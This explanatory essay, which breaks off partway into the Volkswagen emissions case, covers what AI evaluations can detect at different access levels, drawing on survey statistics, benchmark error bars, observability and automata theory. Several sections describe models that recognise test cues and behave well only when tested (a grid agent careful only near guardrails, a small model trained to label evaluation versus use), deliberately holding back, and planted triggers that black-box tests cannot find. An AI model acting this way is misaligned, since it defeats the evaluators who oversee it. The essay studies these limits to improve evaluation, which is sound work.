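# What AI evaluations can and cannot observe at different levels of access

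## What a test can see, and why more tests do not correct a bias

An AI evaluation is a structured test used to draw a conclusion about an AI system. Researchers usually give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations test what the system can do, while others look for behaviour its developer does not want (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model. The evaluator is the person or organisation that runs the evaluation, and may or may not work for the developer.

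Evaluators differ greatly in what they can see. Some see only the system's answers. Others can also read the reasoning text that the system writes before it answers, the numbers inside its neural network, or the data its developer trained it on. An evaluator with little access can reduce random error by running more tests, but more tests do not correct a bias. The best-documented demonstration of this comes from surveys of vaccination.

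### A very large survey and a small one

In the spring of 2021, several online surveys asked US adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The largest, the Delphi–Facebook survey, recruited active Facebook users and collected about 250,000 responses a week. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the survey's estimates with the count of doses kept by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By the end of May, the survey estimated that 70 percent of adults had received at least one dose, while the CDC's figure was 53 percent, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021).

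That is an overestimate of 17 percentage points. The CDC's count is also imperfect, but even if it was off by 5 percent, the gap would be between 14 and 20 points. The survey's margin of error was too small to see on Bradley and colleagues' graph.

The Axios–Ipsos poll was much smaller, with about 1,000 respondents per wave, but more accurate. It missed the CDC's figure by 4.2 points in mid-May, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues also calculated each survey's effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample that would have had the same mean squared error. Delphi–Facebook collected a quarter of a million responses a week, but its effective sample size for estimating the national vaccination rate in April 2021 was less than 10.

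The calculation rests on an identity that one of the co-authors, the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng, had published earlier. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, wrote the error of a sample average, meaning the sample's average minus the population's, as a product:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether a person's answer gets into the data and what that answer is. It is zero if vaccinated and unvaccinated people respond at the same rate, and positive if vaccinated people respond more readily, in which case the survey overestimates vaccination. N is the size of the population and n the size of the sample, so the square root measures how much of the population is missing from the data, and it falls to zero when everybody answers. The standard deviation σ measures how much people's answers differ.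 If everyone has had the vaccine, σ is zero and a single answer is enough. For a yes-or-no question, σ is largest, at 0.5, when the population splits evenly, as it roughly did in the US in April 2021.

The identity is algebraic and assumes nothing about how the sample was drawn. With 250 million adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32. If σ is 0.5, a correlation ρ of 0.011, which few people would notice in any other setting, is enough to produce an error of 17 points. In a random sample, ρ is around 1/√N, or about 0.00006 for this population.

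More responses would not have corrected the estimate unless the sample included nearly the whole population. Suppose that vaccinated adults were twice as likely to respond as unvaccinated ones. A true rate of 53 percent would then appear in the survey as 69 percent, close to what Delphi–Facebook reported. Sending twice as many invitations would double the responses from both groups, so the survey result would still be 69 percent. In the identity, the square root gets smaller as n grows, but ρ rises by the same factor, so the error stays the same.

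Bradley and colleagues described this as large samples compounding small biases. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected to that wording in an exchange with them that he published as *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021). He argued that a smaller Delphi–Facebook survey would have been just as biased, because bias persists as the sample grows but does not increase. Shiro Kuriwaki, one of the co-authors, agreed, and added that the bias becomes a larger share of the total error because the rest of the error shrinks. Gelman's wording is the better one to use for AI.

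Education explains part of the big survey's bias. People without a college degree were less likely to have had the vaccine, and their share of the weighted sample was nearly 20 points below their share of the population. The survey's weights did not adjust for education or race. But the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, did adjust for both and still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues could therefore measure the bias but not fully explain it. They could measure it only because the CDC had counted the doses, and they call that kind of outside benchmark rare.

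The Axios–Ipsos poll was good because its organisers recruited their panel by post from a national list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had neither, not because it was small. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found that in India, about 25,000 weekly responses to the same Facebook survey were only as accurate as a random sample of 2 people. Even a telephone survey of about 2,700 people there, with a proper sampling design, was only as accurate as a random sample of 9.

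Yang and colleagues also found that the Facebook data were more accurate for differences, such as the change from one week to the next or the gap between men and women. A bias that affects both sides of a comparison about equally mostly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The Delphi–Facebook team had said that the survey was meant for comparisons and had advised caution with its point estimates. But comparisons can still be wrong. From late July 2021, the US survey showed vaccination levelling off while the CDC's count kept rising.

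### Random error and bias in an AI benchmark

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of the total error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. The rest is systematic error, which statisticians usually call bias. Bias is the same in every test, so averaging over more tests does not reduce it. Averaging does reduce random error, but an evaluator needs four times as many tests to halve it.

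Suppose a company wants to know how often an AI agent correctly handles refund requests. The agent succeeds on 90 percent of the requests in a benchmark. It succeeds on 85 percent of the requests that real customers send, which are vaguer and angrier, but the company sees only the benchmark results.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error for pass/fail tests as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed success rate and n is the number of independent questions. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of s. The table below shows the company's results if the observed rate is exactly 0.90. The last column combines the standard error with the bias of 0.05 by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

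| Tests | Standard error | 95% interval | Contains 0.85? | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.841 to 0.959 | Yes | 0.058 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.881 to 0.919 | No | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.894 to 0.906 | No | 0.050 |

With 100 tests, the interval contains the rate that matters, 0.85, only because it is wide. If the company repeated the 100-test run many times, intervals built this way would contain 0.85 about 55 percent of the time, not the nominal 95 percent. With about 140 tests or more, the interval around an observed rate of 0.90 excludes 0.85. Increasing the number of tests from 100 to 10,000 reduces the typical error only from 5.8 percentage points to 5.0, and the resulting interval will almost never contain 0.85.

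The last interval is correct as a statement about the benchmark. Miller's formulas treat the questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions, and the interval estimates the average over that population. The formulas cannot check whether customers' requests belong to it. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction in a 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation. As ExecutiveGov summarises it, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, while "generalized accuracy" is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. That estimate applies to customers' requests only if they are similar to the benchmark questions. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability* (2026), a comment sent to NIST by researchers there, refers to a growing number of field reports of AI agents whose results in deployment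 do not match their benchmark results.

Evaluators often get even the random error wrong. Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage will tend to miss all of them. When Miller accounted for this grouping in one reading test, DROP, the standard error rose from 0.44 points to 1.34. *evalci* (2026) presents a free software library that evaluators can use to apply such corrections to their result tables. These corrections improve the estimate of random error but leave the centre of the interval where it was. In the refund example, they would make the company less sure of 0.90 without moving the estimate towards 0.85.

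Some ways of reducing noise introduce bias. A language model picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model give the same answer every time, so the score varies less, but it also changes the quantity being measured. Miller advises against it. In one of his worked examples, with true-or-false questions, the expected score rises from 0.67 to 0.75 because the model now always gives the answer it previously only favoured.

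A better test does sometimes correct a bias. Benchmark questions can get into a model's training data, and the model then scores higher than it would on new questions. For this reason, an evaluation programme that NIST announced in July 2026 keeps its test data from developers (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, 2026). The remedy resembles that of the Axios–Ipsos poll. NIST changed how the questions reach the model, and the number of questions makes little difference.

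Meng's identity, however, covers only errors that arise from which answers get into the data, and Meng notes that it applies only when the recorded answers can be trusted. It does not cover the error introduced when a survey respondent lies about having had the vaccine. Similarly, an AI model may answer differently because it is being tested, and its score could then be biased even if the questions were perfectly representative.

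### What the evaluator's instrument includes

In an AI evaluation, the evaluator observes the system through an instrument made up of the tests, the records the evaluator keeps and the access the developer grants. Two evaluators who run the same thousand questions have different instruments if one stores only pass or fail and the other keeps everything the model wrote. The table lists the main things an instrument may include, with one question that each can answer and one that it cannot answer by itself.

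| What the evaluator sees | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | How often did the model pass? | Did it do the task, or did it exploit a flaw in the scoring? |
| Transcript (the full record of messages, actions and tool results) | What steps led to the result? | Would the model take the same steps outside the test? |
| Chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before or between its answers) | Did the model write that it would hold back? | Does the written reasoning match the computation behind the answer? |
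| Output probabilities | How close was the model to a different answer? | Do the questions resemble those that users ask? |
| Activations (the numbers computed inside the network while it processes an input) | Does the network carry a signal that a statement is false? | Does that signal affect what the model does? |
| Weights, with the ability to train the model further | Can a little more training bring out an ability that prompts did not? | What tools and data will customers connect to the model? |
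| Training data | Did the test questions leak into training? | What did the model learn from the data? |
| Records of use | What has the deployed system done so far? | What would it do in a situation that has not yet come up? |

Some kinds of access, such as seeing a model's output probabilities, reduce random error in much the same way as extra tests. If an evaluator sees that a model gave the right option on a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.7, rather than seeing only whether its answer was right, they know how often it would be right over many repetitions without repeating the question. In one of Miller's examples, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, this cuts the variance of the score by two thirds, which is as much as unlimited repetition of the same questions could achieve. It does not correct any bias from unrepresentative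 questions.

Reading a model's chain of thought can help address a bias that more tests would not correct. A model that scores badly on a test of dangerous chemistry may lack the knowledge, or it may be declining to help. In either case, a thousand more questions would produce the same low score. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, access to the reasoning text can help an evaluator tell the two apart. This works only as far as the written reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing, which the text alone cannot establish.

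If a little further training on suitable examples, called fine-tuning, turns a low score into a high one, the model probably already had the ability, or was close to it. Charnock and colleagues argue that fine-tuning therefore gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model could do. They also argue for giving evaluators access to documents. An evaluator who has the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation, can check whether a refusal comes from those instructions. Transcripts of the developer's own tests can show whether a poor result reflects a limit of the model or a careless test.

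### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted the usual terms for levels of access from software testing to AI. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs to the system and read its outputs, but cannot see its internals. Grey-box access adds varying amounts of internal information, such as output probabilities or selected activations. White-box access is full access to the model. The evaluator can fine-tune it and read its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the output). The paper added the term outside-the-box access for information about how the developer built the system and how people use it, including training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

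Neither white-box access nor outside-the-box access includes the other. An evaluator may have all of a model's weights and still be unable to inspect the data it was trained on, so Casper and colleagues list examining training data as something that white-box access alone does not permit. An evaluator who has only the documents, even a complete set, cannot run the model.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and cannot examine a system's components separately. The first limit rules out the one remedy for bias that Meng's identity offers, which is to sample nearly the whole population. The second matters because many AI products wrap a model in separate filters that block certain requests or answers. When such a product refuses a request, a black-box evaluator may have no way to tell whether the model or a filter refused,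 and the difference matters a good deal if someone later obtains the model without the filter. How much white-box tools help in practice is disputed, and some facts about a system provably cannot be determined from any set of inputs and outputs.

The labels for levels of access do not have fixed meanings. The 2024 definition of black-box access by Casper and colleagues mentions only inputs and outputs, and does not specify whether the chain of thought is included. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, count the raw chain of thought as black-box, which makes sense because it is text the model produces and can be read without access to the network's internals. But only some evaluators with black-box access receive it, so the label alone does not show whether they could have seen a model reason its way to a deliberate failure. The classification of fine-tuning has also changed. Casper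 and colleagues classed it as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box and reserve white-box for cases where the evaluator can also redefine what the training rewards. Rules and contracts on access now use similar terms, so a list of what the evaluator could see is more useful than the label.

### Four questions to ask of an evaluation

The first question is what the evaluator wanted to measure. This should be the quantity the decision depends on, which in the refund example is success with customers, not success on the benchmark. Evaluators often name the benchmark in published evaluations but leave readers to infer the other quantity.

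The next question is what the evaluator could see with the instrument. The answer should cover both the access the developer granted and the records the evaluator kept, because an evaluator who discards the transcripts has only a score.

Sometimes an evaluation does need more tests. For example, 100 tests cannot distinguish a success rate of 0.90 from one of 0.88, but 10,000 can. When the tests are biased, however, running more of them only narrows the interval around the same wrong figure. An evaluator can check whether more tests could help by imagining two systems that differ in the respect that matters and asking whether the tests, repeated indefinitely, would ever give different results for them.

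The last question is what difference other access made, or would have made. The CDC's dose records exposed the error in the vaccination survey, which closer study of the respondents' answers could not have done. An evaluator of an AI system may likewise find that the deciding fact is in a log file rather than in the network, or that access to activations and weights does not change the conclusion.

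## Facts that no test reveals and facts that tests rarely reveal

Control engineers can calculate in advance whether a set of sensors could ever reveal what they want to know about a machine. They use the concept of observability, which Rudolf Kálmán introduced for linear systems. A system is observable if an engineer can work out its complete internal state from a record of its outputs over time.

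### A car on a straight road

Suppose that a car travels along a straight road at a constant speed. Its state consists of two numbers, its position p (in metres from the start of the road) and its speed v (in metres per second). Engineers write the state as x = (p, v) and describe the car and its sensor with two equations:

x' = Ax, where A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]

y = Cx

Here x' is the rate at which the state changes. The top row of A makes the position change at the rate v, and the bottom row keeps the speed constant. The sensor's reading is y, and C sets how much position and speed each contribute to it.

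An engineer who records y also learns how quickly it changes, which is y' = CAx. With two state variables, higher derivatives add no further information about the state. The engineer therefore stacks C on top of CA and finds the rank of the resulting matrix, which is its number of independent rows. If the rank is 2, the number of state variables, the engineer can solve for both position and speed.

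| Sensor | C | CA | Rank | What the record reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | 1 | Speed only |
| Position | [1, 0] | [0, 1] | 2 | Position and speed |

Two cars travelling at a constant 20 metres per second illustrate a rank of 1. One starts at the beginning of the road and the other starts 5 kilometres along it, but both speedometers show 20. After an hour, an engineer can calculate from the speedometer records that each car has covered 72 kilometres, but can't tell where either one started. Two readings from a position sensor, taken a second apart, are enough to find both position and speed. If they are 100 metres and 120 metres, the speed is 20 metres per second.

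Real speedometers have some random error, and a longer record averages it out. The engineer then knows the speed very precisely but still doesn't know the starting position. Finding it requires a different sensor, which can be crude. A single sighting of a kilometre marker, combined with the speed record, gives the car's position at every moment of the journey.

The rank calculation shows whether a system is observable, but not how accurately its state can be estimated. Suppose that a faulty speedometer reads 0.001 metres per second too high for every metre between the car and the start of the road. Then C = [0.001, 1] and CA = [0, 0.001], so the rank is 2 and the car is observable. The engineer can find the speed by dividing the slope of the readings by 0.001, and then work out the position. But any error in the measured slope produces an error a thousand times larger in the speed and a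 million times larger in the position. Here a longer record helps because it gives a better estimate of the slope, though the engineer may need a very long one.

Kálmán's condition assumes that the system is linear and that the engineer knows its equations, and neither is true in a black-box test of a neural network. In a linear system, the engineer can subtract the effect of any known input, such as a press on the accelerator, so the choice of inputs does not affect whether the hidden state is observable. The choice matters a great deal in a neural network, because one question may expose a difference between two models that a million other questions leave hidden.

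An evaluator with white-box access has the network's equations, since the weights define them. But the evaluator usually wants to know things like whether the model would ever help with a cyberattack, and nobody knows how to write that as an entry in a state vector. The rank condition also assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, while some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. An evaluator therefore can't calculate a rank for a language model, but can still ask whether any test would tell two different models apart.

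### Machines with an unknown number of states

In a 1956 paper, the mathematician Edward Moore studied a version of this question for machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input either moves the machine to a new state or leaves it in the same one, and each state produces an output. The experimenter does not know how the machine works and cannot open it, but can choose the inputs and watch the outputs.

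A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a machine with a light and two buttons, labelled 0 and 1. Someone presses the buttons in various orders for an hour and finds that 0 always turns the light off and 1 always turns it on. A machine with two states would behave this way, but so would a machine with many more states that does something else after a sequence the experimenter did not try, such as forty presses of button 1 in a row.

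If the experimenter knows that the machine has only two states, pressing 0, 1, 1, 0, starting with the light off, is enough to show what each button does in each state. Without that knowledge, the experimenter can't be sure which machine it is, however many times they press the buttons. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, other machines would have produced the same results, even though some further experiment would tell them apart.

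A finite experiment can, however, identify a machine if the experimenter knows a limit on its number of states and the machine can always get from any state to any other. But the number of candidates grows very quickly with that limit. For ten states, two buttons and one light, there are about 10^23 possible tables of transitions and outputs, although many of them describe the same machine with its states renamed.

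Language models have a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, so the number of possible inputs is finite. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^50 possible inputs that are only ten fragments long, which is too many to test. Conclusions about untested inputs therefore depend on the assumption that the model behaves similarly on similar inputs. That assumption is often reasonable, but the tests do not establish it.

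Moore also showed that an experiment can destroy the information the experimenter is looking for. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a text on automata from the University of Auckland, presents his result that there is a machine in which an experimenter can distinguish any two states, but no experiment can determine which state the machine started in.

Four states are enough for such a machine. Suppose the light is off in states A, B and C. If the experimenter presses 0 first, A and C lead to the same state, and no later presses can show which of them the machine started in. If the experimenter presses 1 first, the same happens to A and B. Any two states can be told apart by pressing the right button first, but the right button depends on the pair, and the experimenter can press only one first.

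If the experimenter had a second copy of the machine in the same starting state, they could press 0 on one and 1 on the other. Evaluators of language models can usually do the equivalent by opening a new conversation. They may not be able to do this with an AI agent that keeps a memory between sessions, unless the developer lets them restore the agent to an earlier state.

### A theorem about tests of alignment

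Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applied similar reasoning to tests of alignment, meaning tests of whether a model's aims and constraints are the ones its developers intended. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes the model's behaviour in a finite set of interactions.
- The model can respond to cues that tend to appear in tests, such as a standard opening prompt.
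- There are two possible models that behave identically in every tested interaction and differently in some others.

Under these assumptions, the evaluator cannot tell from behaviour alone which of the two models is being tested. The probability of any record of the test depends on the evaluator's choices and on the probability of each response by the model. Both models give each response with the same probability throughout the tested interactions, so each possible record is as likely with one model as with the other. No analysis of the record can therefore identify the model more reliably than guessing.

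The result follows almost entirely from the third assumption, because tests almost by definition cannot distinguish two models that behave identically on every test. The cues help explain how a trained model might come to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, but the proof would work without them, and Moore's machines do not need any. The theorem also does not establish how likely training is to produce such a model. Santos-Grueiro does not present it as a universal impossibility result or claim that good behaviour in a test is a sign of deception.

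A simulation in the same paper shows what the theorem means for sample size. An agent must cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping into lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in the layouts that represent real use. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it detects many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it does not. Santos-Grueiro simulated 100,000 runs of each agent in each setting.

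| Agent | Failures in 100,000 test runs | Failures in 100,000 runs in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 9 | 24 |
| Careful only near guardrails | 8 | 48,381 |

A few test runs without guardrails would have distinguished the two agents, even though another million runs with guardrails would not. These few runs require no access to the agents' internals, but the evaluator must either suspect that the guardrails matter or vary the layouts widely enough that some have no guardrails by chance.

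Santos-Grueiro also derived a limit on how far a model's behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour in use:

difference ≤ √(2I)

The difference is the largest gap in the probability of any action. I is the mutual information, in natural units, between the cues and the setting, so it measures how much the cues reveal about whether the model is in a test. If the cues reveal nothing, I is zero and the model must behave the same way in both settings. In the grid example, I is about 0.22, which gives a limit of 0.66, and the second agent's failure rates differed by 0.48. Evaluators can lower the limit by making their tests look more like real use, which again requires no white-box access.

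Santos-Grueiro showed that a real neural network can satisfy the theorem's assumptions by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its prompt announced an evaluation and a different label when the prompt announced real use. The model gave the intended label for every question in a held-out set. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements without changing their meaning, it gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and in most of the others it gave neither label.

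Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators need to observe a model's internal computations as well as its behavior, but acknowledges that current tools may not be good enough to provide robust guarantees. The argument for looking inside is sound in principle, because if two networks of the same design run in the same surrounding software and behave differently on any input, their weights must differ. But the activations recorded during a test may still look the same, because the part of the network that differs may be inactive on the tested inputs. An evaluator who has the weights has the relevant information, but has no simple way to calculate from it how the model would behave on untested inputs.

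### Triggers that tests rarely contain

Evaluators often face a less absolute problem, in which some test could reveal the unsafe behaviour but few of the tests they run are likely to do so. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculated how large an error this can cause. The calculation uses the term trigger for an input that sets off the unsafe behaviour, and four quantities:

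- ε is the probability that a test input is a trigger.
- δ is the probability that an input in real use is a trigger.
- L is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- m is the number of tests.

A trigger can exist without anyone having planted it. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that its developers tested on data with very little snow. For a driver in a snowy region, nearly every trip is a trigger, so δ is close to 1 even though ε is tiny.

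The argument compares a safe model with an unsafe one that responds identically to every input except triggers. An evaluator who does not know which model is being tested draws m test inputs at random, then estimates how much harm the model will do in use. Each input has probability ε of being a trigger, so the probability that none of them is a trigger is (1 − ε)^m. If none is a trigger, the evaluator sees the same responses from either model and has to give the same estimate. The harm the two models do in use differs by at least δL, so the estimate must be wrong for at least one of them.

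From this, Srivastava derives a minimum for the expected error on whichever of the two models the evaluator estimates less well:

expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Suppose that one test input in a million is a trigger (ε = 0.000001), but in actual use one request in five is (δ = 0.2). The safe model never does harm and the unsafe model always does harm on triggers, so L = 1. If the evaluator runs 100,000 tests, the probability that they contain no trigger is about 0.905, so the expected error is at least 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045.

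This minimum is conservative. An evaluator who has seen no triggers could estimate the harm as 0.1, halfway between the safe model's 0 and the unsafe model's 0.2, and be wrong by 0.1 either way. Srivastava's proof first converts the estimate into a choice between the two models, which halves the minimum it can prove.

The evaluator needs about ln(20)/ε tests, or roughly 3/ε, to have a 95 percent chance of encountering at least one trigger. The table shows how much the results depend on ε. The last column keeps δ at 0.2 and L at 1.

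| Trigger rate in tests (ε) | Tests for a 95% chance of one trigger | Chance that 100,000 tests miss every trigger | Minimum expected error after 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.005% | 0.000002 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 37% | 0.018 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 90% | 0.045 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 99% | 0.050 |

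Running more tests is a good way to find the one-in-a-thousand trigger, so an evaluator who ran 100 tests should run a few thousand. Tests can also reveal the one-in-a-million trigger in principle, but 100,000 of them probably won't.

Even three million tests would usually show only that the unsafe behaviour exists. The two-model argument assumes δ is known, but an evaluator has to determine it, and it depends on what users ask. An evaluator can learn what users ask from the developer's usage records, but not by testing the model on more questions of the evaluator's own choosing.

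### What a clean record is worth

The same arithmetic applies to evaluations in which no failures occur. If the true failure rate is r, the probability of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, 3/n is therefore an upper limit on the failure rate with 95 percent confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

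After 100,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. A service with 100 million daily requests could still fail 3,000 times a day at that rate. The limit also applies only to the kind of inputs that the evaluator sampled. The unsafe model in the example above would probably pass 100,000 tests, and the evaluator could correctly report that it fails on less than 0.003 percent of test inputs, even though it would do harm on 20 percent of requests in use.

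Software engineers debated such limits well before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether testing could establish the reliability of systems such as flight controls. They assumed that testers run the software under its actual operating conditions, so the difficulty they describe comes only from the requirement that failures be extremely rare.

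Designers of life-critical systems traditionally aimed for a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of 1 to 10 hours. At one in a billion for a 10-hour flight, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would take 114 years on average. A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate, so a proper estimate would take longer.

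Butler and Finelli considered whether testers could get around this by fixing bugs as they find them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment from the earlier literature, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to these figures. For a flight controller that processes ten inputs a second, the target is a failure probability of about 3 × 10^−15 per input, which the trend line reaches after programmers remove 23 bugs. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. This estimate optimistically assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data.

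Their abstract raises a similar objection to running several separately written programs and taking a vote among their outputs. The approach works well if the programs fail independently, but testers cannot verify independence at such low failure rates without the same impractical amount of testing.

There is an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time depends on how often the system receives an input in real operation:

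| Inputs in real operation | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli warn that the shorter times are optimistic. Slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone also has to decide whether each output is correct. In many AI evaluations, judging the outputs is the main constraint, because developers can run thousands of copies of a language model at once. Deciding whether a long answer contains dangerous advice is also harder than checking a number from a flight controller.

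Other specialists have drawn somewhat different conclusions. Littlewood found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest reliability claims. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore also argued that when reliability can be quantified, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. These positions are compatible because ordinary testing can support a target of one failure in a thousand, but usually not one in a billion.

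Butler favoured formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. A page on the NASA website that Butler curated recommends them for life-critical systems, because the reliability those systems require is too high for anyone to quantify. Formal methods require access to the program itself. Even with full access, they are hard to apply to a general-purpose language model, because a proof also needs a precise specification. Engineers can specify which movements of a wing flap are safe much more easily than which sentences are harmless.

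### Choosing the tests and looking inside

Srivastava's bound of 0.045 is a worst case. It applies to a pair of models that respond identically to everything except triggers, and Srivastava notes that ordinary trained models need not behave this way. If an unsafe model also behaves slightly oddly on some non-trigger inputs, an evaluator may notice a problem long before hitting a trigger.

The bound also assumes that the evaluator draws tests at random from a fixed collection, but many evaluators choose each test based on earlier results. Someone testing the self-driving car, for example, might notice that it slows down too late on wet roads and decide to try snow. Choosing tests this way raises ε without any new access.

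For an evaluator who can choose freely, Srivastava proves a separate bound:

expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

It assumes that the triggers are spread among the possible inputs so that every question is equally likely to hit one. But then real users are also unlikely to hit one, so the bound depends on ε and not on δ. With the same numbers as before, the minimum error is about 0.0000002, 200,000 times smaller than 0.045. The result shows that a clever evaluator may still fail to find a rare trigger, but not that the evaluator will badly underestimate the harm in use.

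For that to happen, users must encounter the triggers far more often than a determined evaluator can find them. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can plant a behaviour in a model that outsiders cannot feasibly find with black-box tests. This result concerns deliberate concealment and does not indicate how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

Srivastava also analyses an evaluator with white-box access, who uses a probe. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, in this case whether an input is a trigger. The number of samples this evaluator needs depends on the probe's accuracy and no longer on ε. But the evaluator also receives samples of inputs from real use and knows exactly how accurate the probe is. The black-box evaluator has neither advantage, so the result does not show that looking inside the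 model is enough by itself.

The samples from use account for most of the advantage. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 90 percent of triggers and 90 percent of other inputs, and the evaluator wants to estimate the harm to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. Srivastava's formula then requires about 62,000 samples from use and the same number of test inputs. An evaluator who had no probe and scored the model's answers to real requests would need about 740 samples, according to the same statistical inequality that Srivastava uses. Both evaluators have to judge how harmful each answer is.

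The formulas that correct for the probe's errors also contain a mistake, because one step of the derivation drops a factor equal to the trigger rate. In the running example, the true average harm is 0.20, but an evaluator who applied the formulas to samples from use with this probe would get an estimate that approached 0.11 as the number of samples grew. The mistake does not affect the black-box bound, which is proved separately.

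Without samples from real use, the probe would have helped very little. The 100,000 test inputs in the example contain 0.1 triggers on average, so the probe would most likely have none to detect, and it would mistakenly flag about 10,000 harmless inputs. The evaluator would also normally need examples of triggers to build the probe and measure its accuracy, and the tests did not provide any.

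## The Volkswagen emissions tests

In September 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. In the laboratory, the cars met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of air pollutants, but on the road they emitted many times as much. Investigators eventually tested the cars on laboratory rollers and public roads and examined their engine software, and they learned something different from each method.

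### A fixed drive on rollers

Regulators certify new cars using tests on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a prescribed speed schedule while instruments measure the exhaust. The main US test cycle, FTP-75, imitates a city trip with frequent stops. It lasts about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 kilometres. The limit for the cars in this case was 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre.

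The test cycle is public and always the same, so any laboratory can repeat the test and compare cars fairly. But regulators wanted to know how much the cars would pollute in ordinary use, so US rules prohibit defeat devices, which make emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can expect in normal use. There are exceptions, such as devices that protect the car from damage.

The laboratory's instruments recorded only what came out of the tailpipe during standard cycles. The rules also called for tests of cars that had covered at least 50,000 miles, but these took place on rollers too. No US rule required road tests of passenger cars (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*).

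### Three diesel cars in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had hired Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on American roads. European researchers had already found that diesel cars in Europe emitted four to seven times the NOx limit on the road. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia team, ICCT wanted to use cars sold in the US to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

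The team tested three cars in the spring of 2013 and called them Vehicles A, B and C. Vehicles A and B had the same 2.0-litre engine but removed NOx differently. Vehicle A stored it in a trap that the engine had to clean regularly, while Vehicle B injected a urea solution into the exhaust. Vehicle C had a 3.0-litre engine and also used urea. Two of the cars came from rental agencies and one from a private owner, and none showed any fault codes.

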